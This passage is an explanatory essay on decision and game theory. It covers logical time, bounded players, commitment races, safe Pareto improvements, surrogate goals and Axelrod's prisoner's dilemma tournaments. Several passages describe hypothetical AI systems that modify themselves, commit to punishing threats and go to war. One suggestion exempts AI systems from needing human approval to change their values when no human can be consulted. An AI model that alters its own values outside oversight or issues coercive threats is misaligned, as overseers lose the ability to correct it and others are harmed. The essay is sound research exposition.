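The drawback is that the agent must also honour bets on mathematical claims it now knows to be false. For example, a reliable predictor might offer $10,000 if the trillionth digit of π is even, but only to agents who would pay her $100 if it is odd. Before doing the calculation, the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half, so agreeing has an expected value of $4,950. It then calculates that the digit is odd and hands over $100, even though the digit, unlike the result of a coin toss, could not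 have been different.

The agent also needs a cut-off between the deductions it uses and those it disregards, because it couldn't work out expected payoffs without any mathematics. In 2015 Soares and Fallenstein wrote that nobody had a satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. Researchers have since developed programs called logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements and refine them over time. But an agent using one still has to choose how early a set of probabilities to act on, and the early ones are crude. Demski thinks the case for disregarding observations is strong when the agent starts with meaningful probabilities, and weaker for disregarding mathematical deductions.

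### Logical time

The predictor moves first in clock time in every version of Newcomb's problem, but in this version the agent has more computing power. Neither the order of their moves nor their relative computing power explains who has the advantage, so some researchers order decisions by what they call logical time. One decision comes later than another in logical time if whoever makes it can take the other as given. For example, a driver who plans her route around the rush hour decides later in logical time than the commuters she is avoiding, even if she sets off before they wake up.

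In Drescher's problem, the agent simulates the prediction before choosing, so its final choice comes after the prediction. But the predictor relies on the general fact that such agents take both boxes, so that fact comes before the prediction. One remedy is for the agent to decide quickly, which moves its choice to an earlier point. The other is for it to disregard its calculations, so that it chooses late but follows a policy that looked best earlier. A weak agent can't simulate the predictor, so it can't move late. Extra computing power lets an agent move later, which hurts it only if its opponent knows that it will do so.

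Logical time is useful for describing such cases but hard to turn into a rule. When two FairBots reason about each other, neither comes first. Two bargainers may each know something general about how the other thinks, so each is earlier in one respect and later in another, and there is no agreed way to say who is earlier overall. Two agents who both see an advantage in being early also have a reason to commit before thinking.

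### Whether the problem is fair

The problem looks fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. But one reader noted that the problem doesn't specify what happens if the predictor reaches no conclusion. If she then leaves B empty, an agent that takes one box after a long calculation gets nothing, while one that does the same after a short calculation gets $1,000,000. That version is unfair because the agents make the same choice and differ only in how they reach it.

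Another reader objected to a formal version in which the predictor has an axiom that the agent's reasoning is consistent. The agent can't have the matching axiom about the predictor, because two systems that each assume the other's consistency are both inconsistent. On this view, the predictor succeeds because of an assumption that only one side can make.

A more basic worry is that a weak enough predictor is no different from a rock. One sceptic joked about a "predictor" in the prisoner's dilemma whose program just defects, with a comment explaining that it defects only because it knows its opponent will. An agent clearly shouldn't cooperate with that program. But a genuine predictor does seem different, because it would have predicted something else if the agent's general policy had been different. An agent that can read the predictor's program can check whether the program uses any information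 about the agent. In one intermediate case, the predictor assumes that all powerful agents take both boxes. A single agent's policy then has no effect on the prediction, so that agent should take both.

Dai prefers to call a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and he thinks this problem captures an aspect of bargaining. He also sees no reason to exclude a problem that looks solvable, and has sketched a revised theory that he thinks does better on it, though less elegantly than he had hoped. The participant who had asked whether the problem was fair suspected that any theory good at such problems would be bad at others. Dai replied that if one theory does well on problems like this and another does well on the rest, an agent could use a meta-theory that identifies the type of problem and then applies the appropriate theory. The meta-theory is itself a decision theory, and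 it should do well on both types.

This works only if identifying the problem doesn't change it. Suppose the predictor leaves B empty for any agent that takes more than 1,000 steps to decide. Suppose also that some boxes come from a program that always leaves B empty, and that an agent needs 2,000 steps to tell this program from the predictor. An agent that takes one box without checking gets $1,000,000 from the predictor and nothing from the program. An agent that checks first gets $1,000 from each. No agent can get the best result in both problems, which is $1,000,000 from the predictor and $1,000 from the program.

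Even an agent that can identify its problem without penalty may not do well in both problems. The earlier theorem describes two simple problems and shows that no modal agent can solve both, and it holds for agents that know which one they face. Like any decision theory, the meta-theory has its own version of DP(XDT). The meta-theory may still be a sensible compromise. In the example with two sources of boxes, taking one box without checking has the higher average payoff unless more than 99.9% of the boxes come from the program.

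### The tyranny of the weak

Economists had described a similar disadvantage of being the stronger player two decades earlier. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, analyse a repeated game between a limited player and an unlimited one. The limited player must use a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. The machine must be connected, meaning it can get from any state to any other. The unlimited player may use any strategy.

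Gilboa and Samet prove that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy against connected automata. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, restate the theorem for infinitely repeated games with the long-run average as the payoff, and for a strategy that a computer could carry out. Roughly, the unlimited player can experiment until it knows how to get the highest payoff against the machine, and then do that forever. The experiments don't affect the long-run average, and they can't do permanent damage because the machine is connected. Fortnow and Whang point out that without that condition, a "vengeful" machine could punish a player forever for one early move.

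The stronger player thus has a uniformly best strategy against a large class of opponents. But Gilboa and Samet also show that the weaker player can sometimes use the existence of this strategy to "blackmail" the stronger one, hence their subtitle, "The Tyranny of the Weak". The weaker player knows that the stronger one will work out which machine it has chosen and play a best response, so choosing a machine amounts to moving first.

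A machine with four states is enough to show this in the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. It starts in state 1.

| State | Machine's move | Next state if opponent cooperates | Next state if opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | Cooperate | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Cooperate | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | Defect | 1 | 4 |

An opponent that always cooperates gets 0, 2 and 2 in each cycle of three rounds. If it defects in state 3, it gets 3 instead of 2, but the machine then moves to state 4, where the opponent has to cooperate and get 0 to restart the cycle. The next table gives the long-run averages.

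| Opponent's behaviour | Opponent's average | Machine's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Defects only in state 3 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Defects only in state 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

The opponent can't earn more than 1.33 by behaving any other way, so an unlimited player that best-responds cooperates in every round, while the machine defects in a third of them. A machine with more states could defect in almost half the rounds, which would raise its own average to nearly 2.5 and leave its opponent with barely more than 1.

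The unlimited player could do better if the weaker player knew it would defect forever against any machine designed to take more than an equal share. The four-state machine would then earn only 1, so the weaker player would do better to submit a machine that settles into mutual cooperation, and both players would get 2. This strategy isn't dominant, because against the four-state machine it earns 1 instead of 1.33. Dominance compares strategies against a given machine and doesn't include their effect on which machine the weaker player chooses.

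Weakness gives a player no such advantage in a zero-sum game. According to Gilboa and Samet, the unlimited player can hold the automaton to its security level in the long run, even if the machine isn't connected. In matching pennies, a machine that can't randomise eventually loses every round. When both players are machines, however, the larger one has a lasting advantage only if it is exponentially larger. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, shows that as the machines grow, the value of a repeated zero-sum game approaches that of a single round, even if one machine's size is a fixed power of the other's, such as its square or cube.

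Learning how a machine works can also take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine for the prisoner's dilemma that works like a combination lock. It defects until its opponent has played a particular sequence of moves, then cooperates as long as the opponent defects. A machine with 21 states can require a sequence of 20 moves, and there are over a million such sequences. Whatever strategy the opponent uses, some such machine will keep defecting for about a million rounds. If the weaker player can use any reasonably fast program instead of a finite automaton, there are programs against which no computable strategy comes close to the best possible result, even after a period of learning. In matching pennies, by contrast, a single computable strategy is dominant against all such programs.

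The commenter who said of the $9 rock that "the better predictor wins" would therefore be right about matching pennies against a machine, but wrong about the four-state machine. Prediction still helps the unlimited player there, who gets 1.33 by working out the machine and only 1 by always defecting. The unlimited player loses out because its opponent knows it will adapt, as in Brams's paradox of omniscience. If a weaker player doesn't know this and submits a machine that always cooperates, the weaker player gets 0 and the unlimited player gets 3.

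## Two agents racing to commit first

The four-state machine and the driver who throws out the steering wheel both do well because their opponents will study them and adapt. If both players understand this, each wants the other to adapt, so each has a reason to commit first. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this race can end very badly for everyone, though he describes his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held". He notes that people had been thinking about the problem since 2009.

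### Why agents want to commit early

Kokotajlo's argument is about consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. Such an agent is a bully, because it will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It is also a coward, because it gives in to a credible threat even if the threat was made only because it was expected to give in. Reputation usually limits both behaviors. A child who hands over lunch money can expect to lose it again tomorrow, so even a consequentialist child may refuse. But when the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little enough, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the other does.

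"First" here means first in logical time rather than clock time, the same ordering that mattered when an agent could simulate its predictor. Each agent gradually learns about the other, and yields to any commitment it learns about before making its own. Suppose Ann binds herself on Monday, and Bob, who has heard nothing about it, binds himself on Friday. Neither has influenced the other, so they might as well have acted at the same moment. But if Bob works out on Sunday what Ann will do on Monday, and hasn't yet bound himself, he is already too late to commit first.

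Learning about the other side is therefore risky, but so is committing in ignorance. Kokotajlo accepts that agents will weigh these risks, but he worries that they will still commit too soon, because each gains by committing before the others even though all would benefit from learning more first. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so agents have a reason to do that early too. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned about the idea, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

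### Two reasonable standards that clash

Two agents can end up in a disastrous conflict even if neither wants to exploit anyone. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think about game theory for a little while and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

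Both solutions are well-known answers to how two parties should divide a gain. John Nash's solution, from 1950, maximises the product of the two players' gains, measured from what each would have without an agreement. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's solution, from 1975, gives both players the same fraction of the most each could gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

Suppose A and B are dividing 12 acres of land, and neither gets any unless they agree. A can farm all 12 acres, but B can farm only 6, and neither has any use for land it can't farm. Nash's solution maximizes the product of their gains. If B gets x acres, that product is x(12 − x), which rises until B has the 6 acres it can use, so they get 6 acres each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could gain, which is 12 acres for A and 6 for B. A therefore gets 8 acres and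 B gets 4, two-thirds of each player's maximum.

| | A's acres | B's acres | Product | A's share of its maximum | B's share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 6 | 6 | 36 | 50% | 100% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 8 | 4 | 32 | 67% | 67% |

An agent could sincerely hold either standard. If A, like B, could farm only 6 acres, both solutions would give each player 6. If A then buys a tractor and can farm all 12, Nash's solution doesn't change, and B can argue that A's tractor is no reason for B to lose land. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves 2 acres from B to A, who can argue that B shouldn't get all the land it can farm while A gets only half of what it can farm.

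If A has bound itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to Nash's, A insists on 8 acres and B on 6. Together they demand 2 acres more than there are, and each will fight rather than accept less. If they swapped standards, A would ask for 6 acres and B for 4, leaving 2 to spare. In this example they fight only if each holds the standard that favours it, which is probably the more likely combination.

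### Committing or waiting as a game of Chicken

The choice of whether to commit can itself be modeled as a game. Suppose each agent either commits or waits, without knowing the other's choice. An agent that waits gives way to one that has committed.

| | Column waits | Column commits |
|---|---|---|
| Row waits | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Row commits | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

This is Chicken with the same payoffs as before, except that committing replaces going straight. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent therefore commits a tenth of the time and has an expected payoff of −0.1. If both always waited, each would get 0, but either could then gain 1 by committing.

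Neither agent commits in 81% of games. Exactly one commits in 18%, and in those games one agent gains as much as the other loses. The average loss comes entirely from the 1% of games in which both commit.

To test whether the agents would do better if they could see each other's commitments, suppose that when both try to commit, one notices the other in time and gives way with probability d, and each is equally likely to be the one who notices. Trying to commit against an agent that is also trying is then worth −10(1 − d). This extension, which is not Kokotajlo's, shows what happens when one agent usually gives way in time.

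| Chance that one agent notices in time | How often each tries to commit | Each agent's expected payoff | Games in which both are locked in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | −0.1 | 1% |
| 50% | 20% | −0.2 | 2% |
| 80% | 50% | −0.5 | 5% |
| 90% | 100% | −1 | 10% |
| 95% | 100% | −0.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 100% | −0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

When agents get better at noticing each other, outcomes at first get worse, because committing becomes safer and so more agents try it. Once they notice each other more than 90% of the time, each agent does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does. They need to notice each other 99% of the time just to do as well as when they couldn't see each other at all.

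An agent can also refuse to look, like the driver who wears a blindfold. Someone discussing Kokotajlo's post suggested adding a laser scanner that beeps if the other car swerves. If both drivers did this, neither would have a reason to throw out the steering wheel, and they would be back in ordinary Chicken. Kokotajlo replied that the scanner's value depends on what a driver expects the other to do. Two drivers who guess wrong about each other can still crash.

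### Whether sensible agents would race

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who will "act like idiots" when they meet someone who seems committed. He would refuse an unfair demand just often enough to make it unprofitable, as in the $10 game, so nobody could gain by making the demand earlier. He is especially suspicious of any argument that the agent with less computing power should end up with $9.

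Kokotajlo largely agrees with Yudkowsky about agents that deserve to be called rational. An agent that follows Yudkowsky's policy isn't a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, because it sometimes turns down money to avoid rewarding a demand. Kokotajlo is worried about the agents people will actually build. An expert asked to define rationality today would probably offer CDT, EDT or the rule of best-responding to one's opponent. An AI system might start with one of these and end up in a commitment race before it had learned anything better.

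Wei Dai is less confident that a good solution exists even in theory. He has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and says that everyone who tried seems to have got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky has described what he would do in one particular game, but Dai doesn't know how to turn this into a decision theory, even an informal one. Dai finds it just as plausible that agents will try to win races by being as clever as they can, or will mix racing with trade. Yudkowsky conceded that he didn't know how to solve a basic structural problem, and that he had meant only to describe properties that a solution should have.

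Kokotajlo then suggested looking beyond the usual decision theories. For instance, an agent could maximise expected utility but refuse any action that it recognised would let others exploit it. It could also find a good bargaining strategy before thinking about what hostile agents might have committed to. He pointed out that bullying benefits the bully only if enough of the other agents give in. If many of them have defences against exploitation, a bully will waste resources and get into a lot of fights.

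Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies worst-case outcomes of advanced AI, doubts that such a refusal can protect an agent reliably. It works against opponents who adapt to it, but an opponent may already have committed to high demands because it expected to lose bargaining power by compromising. If it later carries out a threat that gains it nothing, it does so to keep a commitment that looked worthwhile when it was made.

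For example, if each agent in the commitment game above thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will commit, each expects 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from waiting. Both therefore commit and get −10. Neither miscalculated, although each wrongly expected the other to wait. DiGiovanni similarly argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a fight always leaves both sides worse off than some deal would have, but that the risk of one may still have been worth taking.

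Kokotajlo accepted that an agent that never gives in can still get hurt, even though it can't be exploited. He nevertheless expects advanced AI systems to handle these conflicts better than people do, and people mostly cope. Most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare where governments suppress it. Dai was less reassured, because if AI systems learn about bargaining from people, they may be no better at it, and a future exploiter wouldn't have to keep its victims alive and reasonably content as human rulers do.

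### Different starting beliefs

Updateless agents can follow whatever policy looked best beforehand, without racing to bind themselves. Some people expect this to avoid the problem entirely, but Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that it only moves the problem into the agent's prior, the beliefs it had before it learned anything about the situation.

An updateless agent uses its prior to decide how much its later actions should depend on what it learns. If it responds to its opponent's commitments, it can avoid a crash with a stubborn opponent, but other agents can exploit it. Ignoring those commitments makes it safer from exploitation, but it may crash. Soto says no rule settles this choice independently of the agent's beliefs. An agent that expects to meet many stubborn opponents will choose to be flexible. One that expects most opponents to give way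 will choose to be stubborn, and will crash if it meets another agent with the same expectation.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it reacts to whatever it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the difficulty lies in what the past self would have wanted, because the past self has to settle this before it knows whether responding to the other agent would help or hurt.

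One commenter proposed that agents disregard their observations but always use the results of their calculations. Thinking would then never harm them, and races would end sensibly. The commenter was willing to accept some losses in exchange. Soto answered that this works well if everyone adopts the rule, but an agent that expects others to follow it may gain by being stubborn.

Soto raised a similar objection to Yudkowsky's policy for unfair demands. The policy gives opponents a reason to ask for only $5. But an opponent could use the same tactic on the standard of fairness itself, by punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own. If it thinks $7 is its fair share, it can make the $5 standard unprofitable for the other player, who would then do best to accept the $7 standard. Each policy works if the other side adapts to it. Yudkowsky said he would refuse to reward an opponent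 who tried to win by being one level more sophisticated, and that this would be the opponent's loss, but Soto pointed out that Yudkowsky would lose too.

Soto disputes the common reply that sufficiently intelligent agents will find some way to cooperate. Soto thinks it is fair to assume that enough intelligence will solve a task of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but not the task of beating a copy of oneself. As agents become more intelligent, they get better at coordinating, but also at finding ways to take a little more than their share. This seems to be a good reason not to assume that intelligence will eliminate conflict, but it doesn't suggest that conflict will become more common.

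### An argument that there is no hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, gives the most optimistic account. It argues that agents can take almost as long as they like to choose a commitment, because the real deadline comes when an agent reads the other's commitment. On this account, each agent should think carefully before looking. Since both choose without looking, neither can be intimidated, and both should aim for a moderate share.

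The two agents may still demand slightly more than the whole pie between them, so each adds a graded punishment. Suppose both demand 51% and start with 50% each. Each agent destroys whatever the other has above 49%, then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each reduction triggers more punishment, but the process settles at 47% each, so only 6% of the pie is lost.

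The half-point rule stops agents from gambling. If an agent only cut its opponent's share to 49%, the opponent could demand 70% at no risk. It would get 70% from anyone timid enough to ask for 30%, and still get up to 49% from everyone else.

The damage grows with the excess, however. If both agents demand D percent and use the same rule, each ends up with 200 − 3D percent, as long as that is positive. At 55%, they keep 35% each and destroy 30% of the pie. At 60%, they keep 20% each and destroy 60%. The proposal therefore works well for agents who nearly agree, but may not for agents with very different standards of fairness.

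The author soon became less confident. An agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately before committing to anything. Three days later the author reported a possibly fatal flaw that makes the $9 rock a problem again. If agents make an exception for opponents who turned themselves into rocks before knowing about the exception, they reward turning into a rock early and in ignorance. The exception seems harmless because it saves agents from pointless fights and can't have tempted those opponents. A commenter replied that refusing a rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to create the rock, and so makes such decisions rarer. The author thought this might be right, but was no longer sure that races end fairly.

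### Commitments with conditions or delays

An agent might avoid disaster by attaching a condition to its commitment. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (CLR, April 2026) describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Each could instead commit to demand 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment.

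An agent known to back down invites high demands. Suppose two agents who commit conditionally settle on 50% each, but an agent who commits unconditionally gets 60% against one who commits conditionally. If both commit unconditionally, they fight and both get nothing.

| | Column conditional | Column unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| Row conditional | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| Row unconditional | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

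This is another game of Chicken. In its symmetric equilibrium, each agent makes the unconditional commitment 20% of the time and expects a 48% share, and they fight in 4% of cases. Conditional commitments work much better in the prisoner's dilemma than in a dispute over shares, where each player prefers a different agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and need only a way to trust each other.

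The boomerang protocol gives agents time to discover a clash before it becomes irreversible. Agents register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records when each commitment arrived. Every commitment remains tentative for a fixed period, say one minute. Before the minute is up, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, which it reveals only after the minute ends. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, which makes it hard for an agent to prove in advance that it won't back down. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's only if the other agent's minute ends first.

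Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken, and each loses 100 if they crash. If only one goes straight, that driver gains 10 and the other loses 20. Alice throws out her steering wheel after one second. Bob doesn't notice in time and throws out his a second later. In the ordinary game they would crash, but in this version the wheels come back, so each driver can withdraw the commitment. Bob's sealed decision is to withdraw his unless Alice withdraws hers. Alice keeps her commitment, so Bob swerves.

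Both drivers can do better under a further rule that lets Bob make Alice's decision depend on a later commitment of his. He offers a deal in which both stop, and he publicly declares her the bolder driver and pays her 1. Bob then loses 1 instead of 20, and Alice gets 11 instead of 10.

The agents still race, but only for the earlier place in the register, which is much less dangerous than a race to become unable to stop. But Bob could keep his commitment in the hope that Alice will back down, or to earn a reputation for ruthlessness. He could also announce his decision publicly and pay a trusted third party to seal and submit it. The hardest part is probably getting everyone to use the register, since an agent that can bind itself some other way has no need to wait. The protocol also can't help agents who never communicate and only predict each other.

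### Making conflict less costly

If agents can't be relied on to make compatible demands, they could still try to make the resulting conflict less destructive. For example, two armies might agree to have champions fight in single combat and to honour the result. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022).

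In an example from the appendix to the Center on Long-Term Risk agenda, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share for its own values. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. They could keep these demands but agree that, if the demands clash, each will try to take over without using the device. Suppose each agent gets −100 if the device is used and 20 from an ordinary struggle.

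| A's and B's demands | Original outcome | Outcome with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 20 and 80 | 20, 80 | 20, 80 |
| 50 and 80 | −100, −100 | 20, 20 |

The agreement never makes either agent worse off and doesn't require them to agree on what is fair. It also leaves their bargaining power unchanged, as long as they make the same demands they would have made without it.

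That condition is difficult to meet, because agents who expect a milder conflict may demand more. In the earlier commitment game, suppose the agents replace the crash in which each loses 10 with one in which each loses 2. If each still commits a tenth of the time, each agent's expected payoff improves from −0.1 to −0.02. But each now has a reason to commit more often, and in the new equilibrium each commits half the time and expects −0.5, which is worse than the original −0.1. Insurance companies face the same problem when insured drivers take more risks.

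Agents can reduce this temptation by choosing fallbacks that don't reward bold demands. Yudkowsky suggested that each agent start with the division it considers fair, then make a series of offers, each leaving itself much worse off and the other side slightly worse off than the one before. In the land example, A could reduce its own share by 2 acres and B's by 1 acre at each step, and B could do the reverse.

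| Offer | A's proposal (acres for A, B) | B's proposal (acres for A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8, 4 | 6, 6 |
| Second | 6, 3 | 5, 4 |
| Third | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |

They agree on the third offer and leave 6 acres unused, which is wasteful but better than a war. If A had begun by asking for 9 acres, they would have agreed on 3 acres for A and none for B, so A would have done worse by being greedier. Smaller reductions in the other side's share would waste less land but would also punish greed less.

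An agent can still decline to take part in the procedure. DiGiovanni imagines an AI with human-friendly values, Friendly, bargaining with a misaligned one, Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if the alternative is a terrible fight. It expects Friendly to demand more if the fallback is milder, so it declines. Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part, but to make the promise credible, it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused.

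The agenda distinguishes two forms of this promise. An agent satisfies participation independence if it makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart joins the arrangement. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if it makes the same demand as it would have made had it known from the start that the counterpart wouldn't join. Suppose an agent demands 60% from everyone because it expects most others to accept milder conflicts, but would have demanded only 50% from a counterpart it knew would refuse. This agent satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. A counterpart that refuses the arrangement then faces a higher demand and has no milder fallback, so a destructive conflict becomes more likely. Researchers haven't settled which promise agents will need.

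Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the doomsday example, each might prefer a form of struggle that it is more likely to win, which would restart the original dispute. A 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues gives conditions under which each agent prefers to use the same safe Pareto improvement. This improvement leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. In the land example, this guarantees A at least 6 acres and B at least 4.

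The proof requires agents to commit independently and be able to verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances. They must also believe that agents that refuse the arrangement won't bargain harder against ones that accept it. DiGiovanni questions these assumptions in the agenda, since a counterpart may react to crude information, such as whether an agent uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and demand more from agents that do. One of the paper's algorithms also offers its fallback so freely that a counterpart has little to lose by bargaining harder, though he thinks a conditional offer would fix this.

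### Threats against a surrogate goal

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement applies to blackmail. An agent gives its successor a surrogate goal, something the agent doesn't care about, so that threateners will target that instead of what the agent values. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to burn down a victim's house, which would leave each of them worse off by 10. The victim arranges for a representative to care about a worthless painting as much as the house, and to give in to threats against either equally often. If burning the painting would leave the blackmailer worse off by only 9.9, she will threaten the painting. She is as likely to get her money as before, and if she carries out the threat, the victim loses nothing of value.

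The order in which the victim sets the representative's firmness and gives it the surrogate goal probably matters. If the representative already cares about the painting when it decides how firmly to resist, it has a reason to avoid provoking threats. But if the victim first decides how firm the representative should be and then gives it the surrogate goal, the victim can be reckless, because the victim doesn't care about the painting. The blackmailer would then have less reason to accept the painting as a target. DiGiovanni therefore leaves open whether agents must adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitments.

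The theoretical case also has a gap, which Oesterheld himself pointed out. Even if everyone does better with an improvement than with their default strategies, it doesn't follow that they should use it, because some third strategy might suit one of them even better. For example, a victim who could credibly refuse all threats might prefer that to having a painting threatened.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to adopt safe Pareto improvements by default, but not with overwhelming probability, because the systems or their developers might rule these out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed all humans, a surviving system couldn't get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests making an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult a human.

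The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, and to study when agents would accept safe Pareto improvements. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, outside experts at a February workshop stressed the need for clearer concepts and for tests of unambiguously bad behaviour. CLR also hopes to delegate some of the research to AI systems, although DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even with plenty of background.

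## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: why no strategy is best against all others

Agents in a commitment race have to choose before they know much about each other. If they meet repeatedly, each can judge the other by its past moves. The usual model of this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) uses payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A strategy is a rule that chooses each move, possibly at random, from the history of the game so far.

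A payoff in the next round counts for a fraction w of the same payoff now, because players are impatient or the game may end before then. Getting 1 point in every round is therefore worth 1 + w + w² + …, which equals 1/(1 − w), or 10 points if w is 0.9.

### Two simple opponents with opposite best replies

Axelrod's first proposition is that if w is large enough, no strategy is best against every strategy the other player might use. The proof uses only two opponents. One always defects. The other, permanent retaliation, cooperates at first but defects forever once the player has defected.

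Against a constant defector, cooperating in any round gives up 1 point and changes nothing, so the best reply is to defect from the start. Against permanent retaliation, a player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − w). A player who defects in the first round gets 5, but at most 1 in every later round, worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Always cooperating is better if

3/(1 − w) > 5 + w/(1 − w).

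Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 > 5 − 4w, so w has to be above ½. (The payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 used earlier give the same threshold.)

Every strategy must make its first move before seeing the opponent do anything. The table gives the most a player can still get after each first move if w is 0.9.

| First move | Against a constant defector | Against permanent retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 9 | 30 |
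| Defect | 10 | 14 |

A very patient player might not mind losing 1 point to a constant defector, but patience doesn't remove the problem. An opponent might cooperate forever if the player defects in the first round, and defect forever otherwise. Defecting first then lets the player earn 5 in every round, while cooperating first brings at most 1 per round afterwards. Against an opponent who permanently retaliates after any defection, cooperating first is better. No strategy is therefore best against both opponents, even if only the long-run average counts.

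None of these opponents predicts anything, and they do almost no computing. A player who could recognise them before the first move could get the best result against each, so the difficulty is not knowing the opponent, rather than the opponent's strength. Playing for the security level doesn't solve this problem, because it means defecting in every round.

### Tit-for-tat and the field it played in

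Since no one could derive a best strategy from theory, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs to a tournament. Each of the 14 entries, plus a program that moved at random, played 200-round games against every other program and a copy of itself. Two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each in a game, and two that always defected would get 200. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

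The eight highest-placed programs never defected first, except perhaps in the last few rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, and the best of the others averaged 401. They did well mainly because there were enough of them, and each earned about 600 points when they played one another. Tit-for-tat won by scoring well with almost everyone, though it can't outscore its opponent in any single match because it defects only after the opponent has.

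Axelrod then found three programs that would have beaten it in the same field. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have averaged 532. Look Ahead, which was inspired by chess programs, would have averaged 520. A revised version of Downing, an entry that estimates how its opponent responds to cooperation and defection, would have averaged 542. The revised version starts by assuming that the opponent is responsive.

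The 62 entrants in a second tournament could read all this beforehand. Tit-for-tat won again, but tit-for-two-tats came only 24th, and both revised Downing entries finished in the bottom half. Some entrants had written programs to exploit forgiving opponents. One of these, Tester, defects in the first round. If the opponent retaliates, it backs down; otherwise it soon starts defecting every other round. Tit-for-two-tats never sees two defections in a row, so it keeps cooperating and averages 1.5 points a round while Tester averages 4. Overall, Tester came only 46th.

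Tit-for-tat's success was less fragile than its rivals'. Axelrod constructed six tournaments with very different mixtures of programs, and tit-for-tat won five and came second in the other. He also simulated a series of tournaments in which successful programs became more common. Tit-for-tat kept its lead, while Harrington, an exploitative program that had finished eighth, flourished at first and then died out along with the programs it exploited. Axelrod calls tit-for-tat robust, not best, and suggests that it benefited from entrants who expected to meet it and designed their programs to cooperate with it.

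Larger tournaments have confirmed that a strategy's success depends heavily on its opponents. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies against more than 170 opponents, and all of them won standard tournaments against that same collection. But when Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of different tournaments, they found no strategy that did well across them. Researchers still describe new strategies as dominant, including one in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* that bases each move on the previous two rounds. It outperforms a wide range of opponents, which is impressive but much weaker than the dominance that Axelrod's proof rules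 out.

### How one player can tie the two scores together

Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent, but some strategies never score less than their opponents and can still give them a reason to cooperate. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can use what they call a zero-determinant strategy to force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the other player does.

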